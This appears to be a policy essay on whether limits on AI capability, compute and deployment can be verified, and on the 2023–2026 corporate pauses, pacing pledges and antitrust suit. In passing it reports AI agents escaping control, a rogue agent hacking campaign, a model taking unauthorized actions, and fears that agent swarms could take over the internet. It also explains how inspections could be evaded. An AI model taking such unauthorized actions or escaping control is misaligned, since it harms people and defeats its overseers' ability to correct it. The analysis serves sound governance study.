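| Military version hard to recognize | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: three failed rounds of talks |

States accept inspectors at nuclear plants partly because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By the 1980s, both superpowers also depended on satellites for much more than nuclear warning. General-purpose AI is hard to limit for similar reasons. A model that writes a company's software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's software, and an inspector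 who studied the model closely would learn about both abilities.

A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964, American and Soviet space rockets looked much like nuclear missiles and used similar launch pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not. Better satellites helped the later talks succeed, but so did this visible difference, which the satellites could photograph.

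### Testing limits on AI capability

The condition that rivals can see a breach in time is hard to meet for a limit on AI capability, because developers can keep new models in-house for months. Harack and colleagues point out that satellites can show the rough size of a data center but not what its chips are computing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, run permitted research or train a forbidden model.

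Even inspectors who could measure chip activity might be misled. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which resemble ordinary use. A developer might also divide a large training run into a thousand small jobs. If inspectors examined a random 1 percent of all jobs and recognized every forbidden one they examined, they would almost certainly detect the run. If they recognized only 1 percent of the forbidden jobs they examined, their chance of detecting it would fall to about 10 percent.

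Nobody knows whether a single breach could be decisive. One extra battleship changed the naval balance only slightly, but a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up research on its successor. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models progress from systems that can automate AI engineering to systems that surpass human experts in every scientific field. It assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of this period as at the beginning. On that assumption, a party that cheats and gets well ahead also advances faster than its rivals.

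The forbidden work is also difficult to separate from ordinary commercial work. In the same model, one stock of chips serves customers, capability research and safety research, and the owner can shift chips among them. The results overlap too, since a coding agent is a product that also helps its maker build the next model. An AI company that stopped improving its models would have to stop improving most of what it sells, whereas a dockyard that stopped building battleships could still build cargo ships.

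An honest developer might be able to catch up after a small breach. If two rivals agree to develop AI at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed, after six months the cheat will be three months of normal progress ahead. That is about as far as the best closed models are ahead of the best open-weight one. The honest developer can then speed up and copy some of what the cheat has done. But if AI has begun to accelerate its own development, a three-month lead may be too large to close. Pacing would then work only if cheating were detected much sooner than six months.

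A breach of an AI limit is also hard to undo, even after rivals discover it. The naval powers could watch each other break up surplus ships, but a developer that deletes a forbidden model cannot easily prove that it kept no copy, and its researchers will remember how they made it.

### Limits on computing power

Because capability is hard to observe, most proposals limit something that inspectors can count, usually AI chips or the total number of calculations in a training run. Such limits become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. One of its methods is to compare the computing power used to train an earlier model with the smaller amount used to train later models of equal ability. At that rate, a limit left unchanged for two years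 would allow models that would have needed about 36 times as much computing power when the limit was set.

Estimates of the rate of progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year and notes that experts disagree about how long such progress can last. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The next table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column is for a hypothetical case in which a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors reliably find any group of more than 1,000 chips.

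| Efficiency gain per year | What a fixed limit allows after two years | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times as much | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times as much | 1.1 years |

Regulators can lower the limit to keep up, but then they have to find ever smaller groups of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) identifies the search for hidden chips as the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the limit falls. Better chips and methods for training across distant sites make the search even harder. *The Closing Window* warns that, at the extreme, a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and that limits on computing power would then probably stop working altogether.

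A limit on training also does not cover other ways to make a model more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several. A developer can run a trained model for longer on each problem, distill a larger model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training.

A rule that limits the share of chips devoted to research would also weaken over time, because the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that total computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much research computing doubles the pace of progress. If research kept a constant share, its computing power would grow 16-fold in two years and the pace would quadruple, even without any gain from more capable AI researchers. To hold the pace steady, the share would have to fall to a sixteenth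 of its original size over those two years.

The limit might also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, however, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power for experiments limits efficiency gains, and that new ideas may get harder to find. Suppose efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year, and its growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. If an agreement froze computing power for experiments, efficiency would be about 8 times higher after two years, instead of the 36 times higher that steady sixfold growth would produce.

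How much this helps depends on the size of the experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those methods using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances are useful mainly at large scale. A hidden laboratory could therefore produce many ideas and still have trouble learning which ones matter.

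Scher concludes that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both. It would keep training well below the scale that seems dangerous with current methods and monitor medium-sized runs, so that regulators could notice if efficiency improved despite the research ban and lower the limits. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma might cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. A ban on research would also restrict ordinary science much more than a ban on battleships restricted shipbuilding.

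### What inspectors could check

Chips are still the best thing to count. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. An agreement could track new chips from the factory and require their owners to account for them, so that nobody could use those chips in a secret project. But the United States and China each have a factory at home, so this works only if each lets the other monitor production there.

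Checking what the chips do is harder. In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in each other's data centers, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that efficiency improves quickly and that developers can train models across many small sites.

In one of their schemes, monitoring hardware on a data center's network makes a digital fingerprint of the data passing through it. The fingerprint identifies the data without revealing it. Later, the state under inspection brings the data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprint, test whether the work followed the rules, and report only the answer. As with the sensor at the missile factory, the other side would learn whether there had been a breach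 and little else.

Part of this already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each side could inspect the code before it ran on the other's private data. The demonstration relied on security features that leading AI chips already have. Harack thinks these features are good enough for commercial models but doubts they could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A treaty might need a stronger system, which would take a few more years of research and engineering.

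Even a perfect system of this kind checks only the data centers that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret ones the hardest problem. *AI 2040* estimates that 1.5 percent of chips could stay hidden. If there are ten million chips, that would be 150,000, enough to run almost 19,000 eight-chip experiments at once. Whether a cheater would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on how quickly a small hidden project could improve its methods.

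Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding hidden projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them and keep them quiet. Detection gets harder as AI takes over research, because a project that relies more on chips and less on researchers has fewer people who might talk. Verification may therefore be easiest to set up before companies have automated most of their research.

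### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but think superintelligence is different. A project to build it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see. The economy would not yet depend on superintelligence, since it would not exist yet. States could also keep military AI out of the buildings that inspectors visit. They think a superintelligence project would therefore be about as easy to control as a long-range missile.

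This does not fit the way companies develop AI in 2026. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding agents, and they use the same researchers and the same kinds of chips to improve these products and to work toward superintelligence. Satellite images can show the largest data centers, but not whether one is serving customers or training a more capable model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development already accounts for most of what AI companies spend on computing power, so heavy spending on research would not look suspicious. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, but inspectors would have to detect the work that leads to it, and the economy increasingly depends on the products of that work.

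The claim is more convincing for a secret government project in a new, purpose-built data center. But Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power. Developers have been making progress on both.

Governments could try to create the separation that is now missing, for instance by allowing most data centers to run only approved models and confining the training of new ones to a few sites with resident inspectors. Research would then look different from ordinary business, much as missiles in silos came to look different from space rockets. Scher lists similar restrictions among 28 possible ways to check compliance, but warns that methods for proving which model a chip is running still face serious problems. Companies would also have to pay to move work that they now do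 wherever they have spare chips.

### Testing limits on deployment

Limits on deployment meet the four conditions much better. Rivals learn of a public release the day it happens. A company that releases a model a month early gains a month of sales and some publicity, which seldom decides a race. Release is also a distinct act, so the other parties can recognize it without examining the company's methods. If one developer breaks the agreement, the others can release the models they have held back and regain much of the lost ground within days.

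One exception is the release of a model's weights, which neither the company nor an inspector can take back, so a single breach can permanently give the public a capability that all the parties wanted to withhold. An agreement on deployment therefore needs stricter rules for open weights than for a service that the company can switch off.

Private use is a larger exception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that some checks would miss large private deployments, such as those for disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and unsafe research. A government that uses a model to break into foreign networks will not announce it, and a company doesn't need to tell anyone which model its researchers use.

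The Partial Test Ban limited only the visible part of nuclear testing. It kept fallout out of the air, but the superpowers continued to improve their weapons by testing underground. A ban on releasing powerful models could likewise protect the public from some misuse while companies went on using those models to build stronger ones. It might even encourage them to do so, since chips that would have served customers could be used for research.

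## What AI companies and governments have done since 2023, and who gains

Limits on deployment are easier to keep than limits on capability, which fits how AI companies behaved between 2023 and the summer of 2026. They delayed or narrowed several releases but hardly ever slowed their work on more capable models.

### The pause letter and the promises that followed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every major developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

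No leading lab stopped. Google said in May that it was training a new model called Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company the same month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not offer this as a concession. We can't infer from this which game the companies were playing, since developers in a stag hunt would also have carried on when nobody could check who had stopped.

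The companies continued development but published conditions under which they would pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. As written, these were promises to hold back regardless of what other companies did, which is claim (c) in the earlier list.

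Anthropic and OpenAI later added exceptions. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. A 2025 clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without them, but only if OpenAI first confirms that the danger has actually changed, says publicly what it is doing, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

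The same reasoning made the danger cancel out of the one-shot models, and it holds only if a second reckless developer adds little danger. The exceptions also mean that one careless company can release all the others from their promises in turn. Still, a company gains less from taking shortcuts if it expects its rivals to match them. The signatories in Han and colleagues' simulations protected themselves this way.

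In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if competitors did not. The third version of its policy kept a narrower promise to delay development if the company believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors went ahead. In Carlsmith's terms, the company had given up dropping out and kept only the option of burning a lead.

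### A model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has already had a model that gave it the chance to give up some of its lead for safety. In April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, said the model was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. That June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, and a less certain gain in finding them, so the danger was more than marketing. Also in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

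According to Amodei, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. He wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," an estimate nobody outside the company can check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark without much sympathy.

When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it put its annualized revenue at $14 billion. By August, it was on course for $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026). A developer can therefore keep its best model off the market for four months in the middle of a race, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and still prosper. The growth came from products that customers could buy, so it does not show that withholding Mythos made money.

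Mythos also changed what Anthropic asked of governments. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited it as a reason to go beyond the transparency laws that the company had supported until then. Anthropic's accompanying framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says it is no longer enough for laws only to make companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei now wanted mandatory third-party tests before the most powerful models went on sale.

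### The calls of 2026

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July led to the first notable pauses in training. OpenAI's lasted about two weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in September while the company built new safeguards.

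On July 28, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Within days, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival lab. The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. A company can support having that option without knowing whether it will ever want to use it. OpenAI endorsed the statement in those terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company's view that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

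Amodei thought that point had arrived by September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI across the industry and that, judging by the July attack, a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

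The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its commitments, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

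Amodei also told developers that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This argument appeals to self-interest, and it is more optimistic than most of the race models justify. A skeptic would also expect the head of a leading company to want a slowdown on those terms.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to admitting outside evaluators too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the evaluators but added that no handful of companies should control the frontier and that open models must be able to thrive. Agreeing required little of the companies at this stage, because the one step they had promised to take lets outsiders watch them work without limiting how fast they go.

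Even letting evaluators in has proved difficult. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for doing so but says they have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Governments refuse arms inspectors for much the same reason. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That contract gives Accenture a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

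### What Washington and Beijing did

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Yet on September 29, he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Each company is to have controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they left open whether the controls should eventually become law. These commitments do not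 limit how capable a model may become or how soon.

Trump explained why at the signing. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying that there would be a winner and a loser and "you're probably not going to have a second place." In the RAND model, this means a very low value for B, the payoff for coming second. A player who values second place so little would find restraint attractive only if the shared danger were very large, and Trump does not believe in the danger.

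Alberto reports that Beijing responded to Amodei by saying he was following a "Cold War playbook." *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese commentators saw the slowdown as a response to Chinese competition and a way to preserve American companies' lead.

Whether a slowdown would keep China behind depends on its terms. If both countries stopped where they are, China would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If a limit applied only to models that advance the frontier, China could continue at full speed until it reached the frontier, and the American lead would shrink. Amodei's package is closer to the freeze. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls that restrict its supply of advanced chips, and in November he backed three more bills on export controls.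 The Chinese objection therefore fairly describes what China would get, even if Amodei's fear of accidents is sincere.

When Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauds in a footnote. The hotline sets no limits on AI development, but it might help each government tell a rival's accident from an attack, provided that the government with the accident is willing to report it.

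### Anthropic's November delay

On November 30, Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlines proposed American legislation. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and a regulator could block a release that was too dangerous. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The remaining principles concern pace and include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

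Anthropic would also slow down first. It had postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it.

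OpenAI replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. It announced no matching delay.

This delay is a small case of unilateral capability restraint, the kind that is hardest to explain with race models. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic ever saw the original date, that only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough, and that the company released new models ten days before it sold shares to the public. But Anthropic also listed the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on October 26. Because a false statement there could bring lawsuits, even Tech Trenches, an unfriendly critic, believes that the company delayed something. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

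### Restraint as a way to limit competition

Commercial interest could also explain all this, even without any risk of catastrophe. A company may want everyone to slow down because competition is expensive, and may want rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. A year later, Sacks called the proposed slowdown a cartel.

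The timing did not help Amodei. Karpf notes that Anthropic had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. The sale, on November 19, raised $81.3 billion, the most any such sale had ever raised.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can subsidize companies, keep out new ones, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each company can gain a lot from such favors and will organize to get them, while each customer loses too little to resist. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) applies this argument to AI using one of Stigler's own examples, the American airline regulator, which never let in a new major carrier in 40 years.

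A rule can even raise the profits of companies that have to pay to comply with it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this raising rivals' costs in a 1983 paper. For example, suppose a large company can make a product for 6 and its small rivals can make it for 10. The rivals' cost sets the price at 10, and the large company sells 100 units for a profit of 400. The government then requires audits, which add 1 to the large company's cost per unit and 3 to its rivals', because the rivals spread the cost of the same audit over fewer sales. The price rises to 13, and the large company's margin rises from 4 to 6. Its profit falls only if it loses more than a third of its sales.

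Townhall makes this argument about Amodei's audits, which it calls fixed costs that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot. But the result depends on which companies the rule covers. If only the large company needs an audit, the price stays at 10 and the company's profit falls to 300.

None of this requires anyone to be insincere. Bruce Yandle, another economist, named this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists argue for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, while bootleggers supply much of the money because the laws leave them the Sunday market to themselves. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. AI is unusual because the same person can be both. For example, an Anthropic employee who fears a catastrophe may also own shares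 that rise if competition weakens.

### The cigarette advertising ban

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television in the name of public health, and economists have studied who gained. In the 1960s, before the ban, cigarette companies spent most of their advertising budgets on television. Much of that advertising moved smokers from one brand to another, so each company had to advertise because the others did. They were in a prisoner's dilemma, and they could not easily agree to stop without breaking antitrust law.

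From 1967, regulators made matters worse for cigarette companies by requiring stations that ran their commercials to also give time to antismoking messages. In 1969, the companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress would protect them from antitrust suits. Congress instead banned the commercials, starting January 2, 1971.

The companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971. The free antismoking messages mostly disappeared, since stations no longer had cigarette commercials to balance. Cigarette consumption per adult, which had fallen by about 7 percent between 1967 and 1970, rose by about 4 percent over the next three years.

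Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1988) and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied the industry and concluded that the companies gained from the ban. Eckard found that profit margins rose and the companies' market shares became more stable, as would be expected if the ban had protected established brands from new ones. But the savings on advertising did not last. The economist Shi Qi found in a 2013 study that the companies learned to use other kinds of advertising and within five years were spending more than before. Navies had similarly built cruisers when a treaty stopped them building battleships.

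So an industry can gain from collective restraint, ask for it, and have sincere reformers on its side, while the public gets much less than it was promised. The request for an antitrust exemption has an uncomfortable parallel in 2026. But cigarette companies used commercials largely to compete for existing customers, so giving up the commercials cost the industry little. A better AI model attracts new customers and does new kinds of work, so developers that slow down together give up some growth as well as some wasteful rivalry. The ban on commercials also did not restrict the dangerous product, whereas a limit on AI capability would. A closer AI parallel to the ban is a pledge by companies to stop releasing models publicly while they keep building them.

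### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in federal court in California. They say the companies violated the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that the agreement reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. They want an injunction and triple damages.

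The plaintiffs rely on what the executives said in public and have no leaked documents. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. To the plaintiffs, Amodei's statement shows that the companies knew the antitrust risk, and OpenAI's statements show that they went ahead anyway.

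The plaintiffs argue that rivals are not allowed to decide among themselves that competing is too dangerous. They do not allege that the fear of AI is fake. Their lead lawyer told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

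Courts have agreed with that principle before. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the justices thought it should take that argument to Congress. A 1969 case more closely resembles an agreement on the pace of development. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay the controls, and the carmakers settled.

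Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing law offers only partial protection. The main relevant statute protects joint research, which is different from an agreement to do less research.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Before the suit, Amodei thought the government should at least enable the talks, while Altman saw no need for an exemption to begin work on shared standards. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI has tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other companies, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever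 Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

An antitrust exemption has little support outside the big AI companies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology firms have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

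American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree with each other to slow down, but it leaves them other ways to do so. A company may slow down alone, and companies may ask Congress to slow them all. They may also watch each other and slow down in parallel, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, because courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they punish parallel conduct. Public promises that depend on what rivals do are riskier, because the same features that help rivals trust each other also make the promises good evidence of an agreement.

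### Whether the danger and the advantage can both be real

Albergotti, who has spent years weighing what he calls corporate BS, thinks that Clark and Amodei believe what they say. He may well be right, but a sincere executive can still favor the version of a rule that suits the company.

A better reply is Ojha's observation, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead, as Anthropic caught up, and now that Anthropic leads. This counts against the idea that he discovered the danger once he had a lead to protect. It counts less against the theory of raising rivals' costs, because a strong company in second place also gains from rules that keep out a third company or slow the leader.

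Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a weak reply to the charge of regulatory capture, since Stigler would have expected companies in a regulated industry to thrive.

The content of the proposals is more useful evidence. Townhall complained in September that Amodei's essay said nothing about liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than audits would. In November, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken liability, that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. An industry seeking protection would normally ask instead for a single mild federal rule and immunity for companies that follow it.

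The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could hurt a leader too. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every 120 days and uses each one to build the next. Adding the wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 to 210 days, slowing the developer's pace by 33 to 43 percent. An independent rival four months behind, roughly where Townhall puts Meta's open models, would catch up in nine to twelve months if the rule did not apply to it.

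If the rule did apply to the follower, the gap would remain and the leader would lose much less. Townhall warns of this outcome, saying that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. Amodei wants the wait to apply to all frontier developers, so the effect depends on how the law defines one. A definition based on spending would preserve the ranking, while one based on having models ahead of everyone else's would make the leader bear the burden of everyone's safety.

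Under either explanation, restraint can benefit the companies themselves, by removing a danger or by removing rivals. The explanations differ in how restraint affects everyone else and in how long it would last. A company that slows down only to limit competition has no reason to continue once a competitor ignores the restraint.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

| Question | If restraint serves to limit competition | If restraint responds to a danger |
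|---|---|---|
| Do companies slow down when rivals do not? | No | Sometimes, at least briefly |
| What happens to their spending? | It falls, or goes into sales | It moves to safety work |
| What happens to new and smaller developers? | They fall behind or disappear | They may catch up |
| What happens to prices? | They rise while costs do not | They rise no more than the cost of safety |

The restraint AI companies have shown so far does not look like a cartel's, because cartel members slow down only together. Anthropic withheld Mythos while its rivals released what they had, and it delayed its January training run without waiting for a promise from OpenAI. OpenAI stopped training in July, and Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing a second time after its agents escaped again. But nearly all of these pauses lasted only weeks, and most followed accidents. A company that has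 just lost control of its agents has reasons to stop, such as lawsuits and frightened customers, even if it has no rivals and doesn't care about a wider catastrophe. Anthropic's January delay is more informative because no accident forced it.

The only evidence on spending is Anthropic's own account of moving engineers to safety work. If this account is accurate, the company is paying roughly the same people to do work that earns it less, which a cartel would have little reason to do. An evaluator with full access could confirm the account.

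There is little evidence yet on how pacing rules affect competition, because none is in force. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, which later researchers can use as a baseline. If that lag widened after a law took effect, and smaller developers went out of business while prices rose, critics would have a strong case. Researchers would need to account for chip shortages, which could have the same effects.

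Share prices, which researchers used to study the cigarette ban, offer an early hint. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its delay made headlines, so investors evidently did not think that six weeks would hurt the company much. But an index provider was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares, so even Tech Trenches does not attribute the whole rise to the essay. It would help to know how other developers' shares moved. If investors expected a slowdown to reduce competition, the shares of every large developer should have risen, and smaller developers should have found it harder to raise money. If they expected only Anthropic to lose ground, its rivals should have gained at its expense.

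January will be another small test of why Anthropic is holding back. Amodei has said that the company will wait longer if its security is not ready, and OpenAI has not promised to wait with it. A company that slowed down only for show, or only to bring its rivals along, would probably start in January whether or not its security was ready.

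## Surveys and stated beliefs about the danger and the prize

Whether Anthropic waits beyond January depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Such beliefs also affect players' choices in the race models. In the simple threshold model, a player whose rival holds back does better by also holding back if the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is how good victory would be and D is how bad disaster would be. Each player acts on its own estimates of that chance, W and D, even if those estimates are wrong.

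### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace, who devised the small arms-race and stag-hunt games, also leads the best-known survey of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), her team wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The team offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those it reached. Nearly everyone answered the first question below and one of the other three, assigned at random.

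| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI comes to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |

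Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

The last row shows how much the wording matters. Losing control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median answer was twice as high when the question specified loss of control, probably because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The median answer is exactly 10 percent for the question about losing control, but well below that for the general question.

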